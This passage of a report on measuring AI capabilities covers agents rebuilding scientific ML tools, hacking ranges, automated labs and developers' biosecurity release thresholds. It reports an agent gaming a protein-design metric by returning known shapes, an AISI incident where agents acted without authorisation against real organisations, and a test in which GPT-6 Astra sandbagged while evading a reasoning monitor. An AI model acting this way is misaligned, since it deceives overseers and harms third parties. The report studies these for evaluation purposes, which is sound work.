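| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 100.5% | 99.9% | 2.1% | 18.2% |

The agents could score above 100% without building better tools because they worked to raise the measure that would count, while the original developers also cared about other things. The percentages are also hard to compare between tools. On ProteinMPNN, the measure is the share of amino acids that match the natural protein. The original tool gets 50.9% right, so a score of 109.5% means about 56% right. Choosing amino acids at random gets about 5% right, for a score of about 10%.

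The molecule tool is measured by the share of its generated molecules that are chemically valid. The original tool scores 97.5%, and the table reports agents' scores relative to the original, so the highest possible score is 102.6%. Every agent came close to that maximum, so the task cannot show which agent is best or whether the paper helped. None of the three measures tests whether a design would be useful in a laboratory.

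Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original ProteinMPNN code for 12 hours on the same hardware, and it reached 89%. Claude Opus 5 therefore did better with an abstract than the published code did in the same time, and two other agents roughly matched the code when they had the full paper. The comparison is a little unfair to the code, because its settings were meant for a longer run and nobody adjusted them. But it suggests that someone with a good agent, the paper and the data would lose little by not having the code.

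Written accounts worked much better here than they did for the laser, even though papers about software leave out details too. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to replicate research papers, note that replication typically exposes details the text did not specify, so whoever attempts it has to explore and test hypotheses as in original research. One reason for the difference is that an agent that doesn't know the right value for a setting can quickly try several and keep the one that scores best. The agents also had the right data, a clear measure of success and a tool that others had already shown to be possible.

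On ProteinMPNN, the full paper raised the average across the four agents from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made almost no difference on the molecule tool, and the results on RFdiffusion3 varied too much to tell whether it helped. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that a paper may hurt an agent's performance if it leads the agent to copy methods that suited the original developers' larger budget.

The test does not show how much of what the agents needed came from the abstract, because no condition withheld both documents. The agents might have done almost as well without the abstract, since the task description already explained what the tool should do and they know a great deal about machine learning. The test measures how much a longer account adds to a short one for an agent that already has expert knowledge, and for ProteinMPNN it added a modest amount.

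The attempts were cheap, averaging about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. Muthupandiyan and colleagues mention that it took dozens of academics to retrain AlphaFold2, a program for predicting protein structures, from scratch, though that was a far bigger job than the two that the agents did well. Because each attempt costs so little, a person can make many and keep the best, which is why Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempt when they discuss the results. The person needs a way to tell which attempt is best, but there usually is one in this kind of work.

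The agents did not have to collect the training data, though, which may be the harder part for some tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think controls on sensitive data deserve more attention, since withholding code does not by itself prevent other people from gaining a tool's abilities.

### A near-perfect score for the wrong product

GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on RFdiffusion3, the hardest tool, without building it. The task was to train a program that generates new protein shapes, but the agent submitted one that looked up known shapes and returned them. Between 86% and 98% of the shapes it returned were nearly identical to entries in a public database of proteins.

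The lookup scored well because the measure checks whether a protein is likely to fold into a given shape, but not whether the shape is new, as the task asked. One program proposes an amino acid sequence for each shape, another predicts how that sequence would fold, and the shape passes if the prediction matches it closely. Shapes taken from real proteins pass easily because real proteins do fold into them.

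Muthupandiyan and colleagues caught this because they also compared the shapes with known ones, and they count it as a failure to do the task. Execution tests are therefore not necessarily harder to fool than written ones. They score a product on some measure, and an agent may raise its score in a way the evaluator did not intend. The lookup cost less than $5 an attempt, compared with $54 for the attempts by Claude Opus 5.

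Claude Opus 5's average of about 20% combines two attempts that scored 58% and 60% with four that scored between 0% and 7%. In both of the higher-scoring attempts, at least 99 of the 100 shapes were almost entirely helices (coils), with none of the flat sheets common in natural proteins. The original tool included sheets in 98 of its 100 shapes. Simple coils may score well on this measure more easily, so even 60% probably overstates how much of the tool the agent had rebuilt.

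However, the agents' failure on RFdiffusion3 is only weak evidence that a written account was not enough. Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran the tool's own published code for 12 hours on the same hardware and it scored 0%, so even complete instructions did not produce a working tool in that time. The 12-hour limit may have been the main obstacle, and only a longer test could show how much of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge.

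A model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues compared harnesses in a smaller test on ProteinMPNN. With the full paper and three hours, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% in one harness and 0% in another, probably because it had trouble calling the second one's tools. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored almost the same in the two harnesses they were tested in. An evaluator who had used only the harness in which Kimi K3 scored 0% might have concluded that the model could not do this work.

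### What the agents may have remembered

ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and many people have copied and adapted its code. That code may have been in the models' training data, and an agent that has memorized it doesn't need a description of it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in two ways.

First, they had another AI model read the record of each attempt and look for details of the original that were not in the documents the agent had received. It found clear evidence in 7 of the 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 were on ProteinMPNN. Second, they measured how much of each agent's code matched long stretches of the original word for word. The overlap was highest, at 6.3%, when Claude Opus 5 had only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper. It never exceeded 0.3% for RFdiffusion3.

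Both methods are rough, because the AI reader was weaker than the models it was checking and an agent can use a remembered idea without copying any code. Muthupandiyan and colleagues call the results moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little evidence for the other two tools. They do not know how much memorisation raised the scores.

Claude Opus 5's average of 101% on ProteinMPNN from the abstract alone is the most striking score in the study, but also one of the most doubtful, because the AI reader flagged all three attempts, two of them as clear cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's 82.1% from the same abstract is more reliable evidence, because the reader flagged none of its attempts and its code had no overlap with the original. This score was only 7 points below what the published code achieved in the same time.

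Whether memory counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. If the concern is that someone will rebuild a tool whose code is secret, the agent would have no code to remember, so scores on a famous public tool are too high. The unnamed commercial tool is closer to that situation, and the agents matched it, but it was also the easiest of the three. If the concern is what an agent can do for a user by any means, memory is part of its ability. A model trained on other people's code has picked up the software equivalent of the weak tacit knowledge that Collins's laser builders lacked.

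### Hacking, where the whole job is digital

Hacking, unlike work on biological weapons, happens entirely on computers, so evaluators can build a copy of a network and test whether an agent can break into it. They don't have to guess how a written answer would turn out in practice.

AISI tests agents on single, self-contained tasks and in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to get through in many stages, each dependent on the ones before it. In its 2025 trends report, AISI found that models completed apprentice-level single tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024, and that one model had completed a task that normally requires a person with more than ten years of experience.

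Progress on the ranges looked much slower at first. On AISI's 32-step range, the best attempt by any model released up to February 2026 stopped at 22. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

Small gains on each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing, as with the critical-failure gates in Anthropic's protocol trial. The table assumes that an agent has the same chance of passing each of 32 steps and can't retry any.

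| Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent whose success rate on single steps improves from 90% to 98% becomes about fifteen times as likely to finish the whole job. Real agents can often retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so the table only illustrates how an agent can do very well on single steps and still rarely finish. Similarly, perfect scores on two separate ABC-Bench tasks are weak evidence that an agent can complete a long series of them.

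AISI's ranges had no defenders trying to stop the agent and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one does not show that an agent could break into a well-defended organisation. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on the model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Even where evaluators can test an agent doing the work itself, a model can therefore show a large advance on one part of the job and no clear advance on another.

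These abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That comparison uses benchmark scores, so it may not hold for long, multi-stage work.

Realistic tests also carry the risk, absent from written tests, that an agent will act against people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in the summer of 2026, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. An evaluator might therefore choose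 to cut off the internet, which makes such a test safer but less realistic.

### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

All the tests described so far produce output that a program can score. Most professional work does not, so Epoch AI tried to find out how agents handle such work by giving them some of its own. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch's tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents have to gather the background information themselves, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it expects of its staff.

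In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. A month later, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Yet the two are roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of the six models in the November round met the staff standard on any task.

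Part of the explanation is that a single score can hide large differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the previous versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead overall and set a record in mathematics, but it was behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If Epoch's work depends more on skills in which Claude models are strong, two models with equal index scores will not do equally well at it.

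The 17-point gap is uncertain. The test had only about a dozen tasks, so two on which one model did well and the other failed almost completely could produce the whole gap. Another test of realistic work puts the models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including biology, cybersecurity and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, since the two groups tested different work. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular job will learn little from its overall rank, whether that rank comes from benchmarks or from a different job.

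How the models fell short at Epoch may matter more than the size of the gap. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In ReproBAIT, an agent could correct that misjudgment by running both versions and comparing their scores, but a research plan has no score to check, so an agent that misjudges its own plan will carry on with the worse one.

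## Robots, automated laboratories and live guidance at the bench

In Hong and colleagues' trial of beginners, only about 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks. That result may soon be out of date if machines can supply the manual skill that text cannot. Agents can already write code for a laboratory robot, and researchers have connected AI models to whole laboratories. Other researchers have put cameras on people at the bench so software can correct them as they work.

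### A model's ideas and scientists' hands

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method of molecular cloning. In each of five rounds, it proposed 8 to 10 variations on the reaction that joins the DNA. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, which the model used to propose the next batch. The scientists answered its questions but gave it no other hints.

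For the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the bacteria that copy the DNA, which gave a 36-fold improvement by itself. The new reaction gave a 2.6-fold improvement. Scientists generally avoid this preparation because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. Laser builders were similarly overcautious when they thought their electrodes needed precise machining.

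The 79-fold figure comes from three repeated experiments, so it is more reliable than the results from the early rounds, which tested each variation only once. Many of the eight best reactions did less well when the scientists retested them. This is normal, because the highest of 44 single measurements are likely to be partly due to luck.

However, the study doesn't measure uplift. No second team of scientists tried to improve the method without AI, and the people at the bench already had the skill to carry out whatever the model proposed. OpenAI also picked a task that suits a model, with results that scientists can count within a day or two.

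Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails then built a robot that follows instructions in plain English, and compared it with scientists on an improved method from the first round. The improved method produced 2.39 times as many colonies of bacteria as the standard one when scientists did the work, and 2.13 times as many when the robot did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists. The robot is therefore nearly as good as a scientist for finding out which method is better, but much worse for making a lot of the product. OpenAI thinks part of the shortfall may come from the nuances of handling cells by hand, which is somatic tacit knowledge.

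### 36,000 mixtures in six months

For its next project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that was already automated, Ginkgo Bioworks' "cloud laboratory", which customers run remotely through software. The aim was to make a harmless test protein more cheaply, using the contents of cells instead of living cells. OpenAI summarises the work in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

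The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous published record of $698. In the full account, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe human involvement as mainly preparing, loading and unloading supplies.

Their own details suggest that people played a larger role. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that the machines ran, and GPT-5 chose mixtures within the limits they set. Software rejected designs that the machines could not carry out, so the model had to produce about twice as many designs as the laboratory needed. The checks worked well, and only two of the 480 plates of experiments in the main series had fundamental design flaws.

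The staff also solved an early problem with reliability. Identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 detected from the data and reported in its notes. Finding the fix required people who could look at the liquids. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed the ones that the machines dispensed badly, and typical variation fell to 17%.

Even the new record came from tubes that people ran by hand. The same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein in the small plates that the machines used for screening, probably because less oxygen reached it. The comparison with the old record is fair, because that record also came from tubes. But someone who hears that an autonomous laboratory cut the cost by 40% might not realize that people did the final test.

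It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first got internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The staff had also just improved two of the main ingredients. Smith and colleagues compared the result with that published record, not with what a conventional search program could have found in the same laboratory. The gains may not carry over fully to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, it made clearly visible amounts of only six.

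### Cells that a robot kept alive

Keeping cells alive takes more judgement than mixing liquids, and AI seemed to help Hong and colleagues' beginners most with this task. *BioMARS* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that cultures cells under the direction of three AI agents. One agent writes the protocol, another turns it into commands for the robot, and a third watches through a camera for mistakes.

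The robot moved three types of cells to fresh dishes, and two days later they were about as healthy as cells that people had handled. For two of the three types, the results also varied 12–18% less. The work took 5 to 8 minutes of a person's time instead of about 60, not counting the time spent building and programming the robot.

The agents still made mistakes, though 96.4% of the commands were right in a test on 300 steps. The camera check rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed roughly three in ten real errors, judging by its published accuracy figures. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes had to oversee critical settings and that the system responded poorly to unexpected events.

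Qiu, Huang and colleagues called their 2025 system "fully autonomous". *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) introduced a larger successor in November with a more modest label, "human-in-the-loop". Its robots grew tiny balls of retinal tissue while an AI model chose the growing conditions. Over three rounds, the tissue's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.92 out of 1. A conventional search program had lower average scores in the second and third rounds, but each method had only one run.

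The system's tissue scoring captures part of an expert's visual judgment. Three biologists sorted 616 photographs into successes and failures, and the software scored each new culture by how closely it resembled the successes rather than the failures. The biologists did not have to explain what they were looking for, so the software could use knowledge that they might never have managed to write down.

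But the researchers left out 85 ambiguous photographs, which are probably the ones where experience matters most. The score also measures only how the tissue looks, not whether it works. The robots tested each set of conditions on three plates, but the main score used only the two that agreed best, which can make the results look more consistent than they were.

### Headsets that watch the hands

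With a guidance headset, a person still does the lab work, and the system is meant to correct their mistakes. The best-known laboratory example is LabOS, from a team at Stanford and Princeton. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes goggles with a small camera that tracks the wearer's hands and a display that shows a warning if they reach for the wrong tube. The team hopes to train new scientists to expert level quickly, but Stanford's licensing page lists the system as a "Lab Prototype".

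In principle, live guidance through a headset could be much better than a chatbot for a beginner. The YouTube videos that helped the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study could show a movement but could not detect the learner's mistakes, whereas a headset can do both. But it can also misinterpret what is in view, as ChatGPT did in the early sessions at Los Alamos.

Most of the controlled evidence comes from other kinds of work. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) compared a headset with a paper manual in simulated knee surgery. People finished significantly faster with the headset, and those who benefited had used the instruments in fewer than four real operations. This is encouraging for beginners, although assembling instruments in the right order mostly requires knowing the next step.

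Welding depends more on the hands. *WeldAR* (2026) compared live headset guidance with video lessons for novices. Six of the participants who started with video strayed less from the correct technique when tested with the headset, though having already practised may explain some of the improvement. A camera can measure the angle and speed of a welding torch, but it would be less help with a skill that depends on feeling how hard to press.

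Headsets can also connect the wearer to a human expert. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes simulated emergencies in which ambulance crews used the glasses to share live video with doctors elsewhere. Communication broke down less often than by radio, but the calls took longer than by telephone. Crew members also overheard less of what was going on, which reduced their shared knowledge and made it harder to coordinate.

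Experienced scientists may want a different kind of help. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), which asked scientists to design AI assistants for physical work, a cell biologist imagined screens in every room that would remind her which step she was on and sound an alarm if an incubator door was open. She already knows to shut the door, but even experts have lapses of attention. A system like this would make up for those lapses but would not by itself turn a beginner into an expert.

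None of these studies shows whether a headset helps beginners finish a long biological task. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) argues that developers should judge guidance by how long the work takes, how much of it people have to redo and how good the first attempt is, as well as by how accurately the system recognises what is in view. A system could recognise every mistake but warn the user too late to save the experiment.

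### Skill replaced, moved and left over

People were still doing a lot of work in all of these projects.

| Project | What AI and machines did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloning study | Proposed changes and interpreted results; a robot repeated one stage | Chose the task, supplied the materials and carried out the experiments |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Chose, mixed and measured thousands of samples | Programmed the machines, prepared and loaded supplies, fixed unreliable solutions, ran the final tests in tubes |
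| BioMARS | Wrote protocols, handled cells and watched for errors | Oversaw critical settings and dealt with unexpected problems |
| BioMARS 2.0 | Chose growing conditions and grew the tissue | Set goals, approved protocols, oversaw preparation and recovery from failures, tested drugs |
| Headset guidance | Showed the next step or flagged mistakes | Did all the physical work |

Models replaced a good deal of weak tacit knowledge. BioMARS 2.0, for example, expanded a one-line instruction to replace the cells' culture medium into a full series of robot commands. But the source did not give the volume of medium, so the system left that value blank. This was sensible, since a guess might have ruined the culture, but somebody still had to know the right volume.

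Automation has had a more mixed effect on somatic skill. Robots took over the repeated movements of routine work and sometimes made them more consistently than people do. Some of the skill moved to the staff who calibrate the machines and prepare liquids that the machines can dispense, who need a feel for the equipment much as scientists needed one for the pipette. The robot's tenfold shortfall in colonies suggests that people also kept some of the original skill.

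Communal knowledge mostly stayed with the laboratory's staff or moved to them. The Ginkgo paper has 52 authors, 46 of them from Ginkgo, and they include people who knew the machines, the software and the biology. GPT-5 did not need to have this knowledge itself, because it could draw on it through a simple interface.

Unusual failures also still need people. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make new materials, a graduate student gets an alert when something goes wrong at night. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Automation lets the student work from outside the room, but someone still has to know what an experiment looks like when it is running properly.

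Automation is likely to require less skill over time. Connecting laboratory instruments normally takes specialists weeks or months. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to control these instruments, which Anthropic says cuts the time to hours or minutes. Agents can also recover from hardware errors on their own "in some cases". If this works widely, it will replace some of the skill that automation had moved to engineers, but people will still have to load supplies and repair broken pumps.

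### More ideas than experiments

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, suggests that most ordinary scientists are not getting through experiments much faster. They should be if machines were already replacing most manual skill. The study analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But it found that the bottleneck in research was moving to physical experiments and to checking results.

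In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested ideas. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

When AI speeds up only the desk work, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes 20 days at a desk and 30 at the bench. If AI makes the desk work four times as fast, the project takes 35 days instead of 50, or 30% less. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take 30 days.

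The survey drew its scientists from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and relied on their own estimates of how much time they saved. Bench work can also become the bottleneck without slowing down, because other work has sped up. The report therefore shows that AI has helped less with experiments than with other work, though it may still have helped with them.

Usage data from another company are consistent with this. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

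Automated laboratories could eventually clear the backlog, but few scientists have one. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who builds AI systems for science, told Hall that these laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal work is much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. The projects at Ginkgo and in Suzhou, where BioMARS was built, show what is possible with the right equipment, but the survey better reflects what scientists have now.

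### What an isolated person would lack

GPT-5's success at Ginkgo shows that a model can direct a well-run laboratory towards a good result, but not that someone with the same model and no laboratory could do the work, because the laboratory supplied the practical skill. Companies that want results in biology still need laboratories, and Anthropic has set up its own, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

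An isolated person would have to do everything in the right-hand column of the table above, from preparing supplies to noticing that a solution has gone bad. They would also have to judge whether an experiment had worked. Ginkgo's test protein glows, so a machine could measure each result automatically, and the biologists in Suzhou had already sorted hundreds of photographs. Few tasks give such clear results, and a model cannot learn from experiments unless it gets reliable results back.

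Someone might try to hire an automated laboratory instead of building one. They would then rely on the skill of its staff, but the staff could ask what the work was for and refuse to do it.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that AI gives a lone actor mainly information and help with problems, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment to put that information to use. They also single out insiders, who may already have access and can avoid some of the usual checks. The results from Ginkgo and BioMARS are more relevant to a group or an insider with a working laboratory than trials of beginners are.

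The comparison with Ginkgo can also make the lone actor's task look harder than it is. Ginkgo's machines tested tens of thousands of mixtures to beat a record, whereas a person following a known method needs it to work only once, and perhaps not very well. Products can also come to replace the skill of laboratory staff, as PCR machines did. If a company sold a reliable cell-culture robot that non-specialists could run, many of the limits described here would no longer apply to anyone who owned one.

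Researchers could measure how far this has gone by giving beginners a harmless task and randomly assigning some of them a robot or a headset. They would need to record every hour of help from staff, because a beginner's success might depend on an engineer's help.

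## Which measurements decide how models are released

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which biology questions to block and who may use a version without those blocks. Developers often have only days or weeks between the end of training and release, which is too short for a laboratory trial, so they rely mostly on written tests and experts' opinions of written plans.

### Thresholds about outcomes, tests about answers

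Leading developers publish frameworks that define thresholds of danger, and they add safeguards when a model reaches or may have reached one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar pair, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

| Threshold | Wording | What it concerns |
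|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats" | Help for beginners |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or can "complete the full-engineering-cycle without human intervention" | Help for experts, or autonomous work |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons | Help for people with little training |
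| Anthropic, CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new weapons | A well-funded team succeeding without a world-leading specialist |

None of the four thresholds refers to the accuracy of a model's advice. OpenAI's High threshold comes closest, because a model could meet it by giving a beginner meaningful assistance, even if the beginner went on to fail. CB-2 refers most explicitly to human success, since it depends on whether a team with the model could do the whole job from design to use.

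To infer these outcomes from written answers, a developer needs a theory of what stops people. OpenAI considers learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", one of the main obstacles for beginners, so it tests models with questions on those subjects. This is reasonable, but these questions don't test the physical skill that beginners also need.

Google DeepMind relied on written tests even more heavily in 2025, by Ho and Berg's count. According to the news article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

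### Three tests out of four

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used four written tests of the High threshold. On three of them, it set the cutoff at the score that the top fifth of experts reach. On the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the cutoff is the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question were used.

| Test | Line | GPT-6 Astra | If refusals count as correct |
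|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four as above the threshold and treated the model "precautionarily" as High, adding that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. It therefore based its decision on the written tests for the time being and chose stronger safeguards because doubt remained.

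The model reached the 80% threshold on the third test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 that the model refused or only partly answered. It would have needed to know ten of those 16 to reach 80%. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, and the adjustment is a sensible way to avoid assuming that a model doesn't know what it refuses to say. But a model that refused every question would score 100%, so training a model to refuse more can make it look more dangerous.

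For the Critical threshold, by contrast, OpenAI relies on low scores. It gave GPT-6 Astra four computer tasks, such as predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function, and checked the predictions against unpublished laboratory results. The model scored below the cutoff on all four. OpenAI admits that these cutoffs are hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

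Low scores are reassuring only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asked for this behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the model sandbags in ordinary tests. But OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect such sandbagging if it occurred.

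OpenAI had much more direct evidence about hacking. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, based on expert assessments and benchmarks that required an agent to produce working attacks. In a test built from recently disclosed software flaws, the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Execution tests can settle a release decision when the whole job is digital and evaluators can run it safely.

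### Anthropic's panels of experts

Anthropic made its first decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It already had some laboratory evidence from a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no sign of uplift, but the protocols were fairly basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic therefore acted on its written tests and trials, in which Claude had a large effect, and helped pay for the larger laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer.

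Sixteen months later, the evidence for CB-1 was still indirect. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold, and treated the model as though it does. The model scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert average. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long written tasks where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. All the evaluations in the portfolio Anthropic describes took place on paper or on a computer.

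For CB-2, Anthropic considers automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gives more weight to experts' judgment. Experts worked with Mythos 5.1 on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends a lot on whom Anthropic invites.

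In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologist was a plant-disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is close to what CB-2 describes, a model substituting for scarce expertise, although the teams only wrote plans and the task was defensive.

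Anthropic nevertheless decided the model had not crossed CB-2. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the last point as an objection to AI advice, and here it helped decide a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies the same reasoning to that model, which had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

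An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but objects that the decision rests on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. It also criticises Anthropic for not asking a third party to check the biological and chemical assessment, though it had done so for some other risks. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

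The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November followed the same pattern. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which teams planned research with the model. Graders estimated that the same work would take 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it and doubts that this method will give warning of a model that does.

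His question matters because a threshold without a number leaves the developer free to decide after seeing the results. But a number can also be arbitrary. No plan could have reached Anthropic's 2025 ratio of 5. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company moved in February 2026 from pass-or-fail thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. This lets Anthropic use more of the evidence, but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict or check.

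### Slower than the models

Laboratory evidence has not played a larger part in release decisions because it arrives too late, as Hong and colleagues' trial shows. The trial began on 26 June 2025, and participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, according to Active Site. For most of the trial, they therefore used models that their developers were about to replace. The paper appeared in February 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, which traced many failures to bad advice, appeared in November 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had just released or was about to release Claude Fable 5.2.

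In the METR article on the trial, Righetti argues that rigorous trials cannot fit into commercial release schedules. He proposes running them separately, perhaps every six months, and using the results to check the accuracy of the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials.

One trial shows how much models with certain written scores helped beginners, but not how much more help to expect when the scores go up. To estimate that, researchers would need at least a second trial with better models, and benchmarks hard enough to measure the improvement. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, and suggests that developers might need to release models more slowly.

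Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. This one took four people more than a year of dedicated work, though he expects later trials to be quicker. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, which falls between METR's estimates for two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models tend to beat the experts on it within months, after which developers can no longer use it to rule out danger.

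He also says that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants an extra model is easy. That is true when measuring what all the models can do together. Finding out which one helps most would require separate groups, and each would have to be large because only about 6% of people finish.

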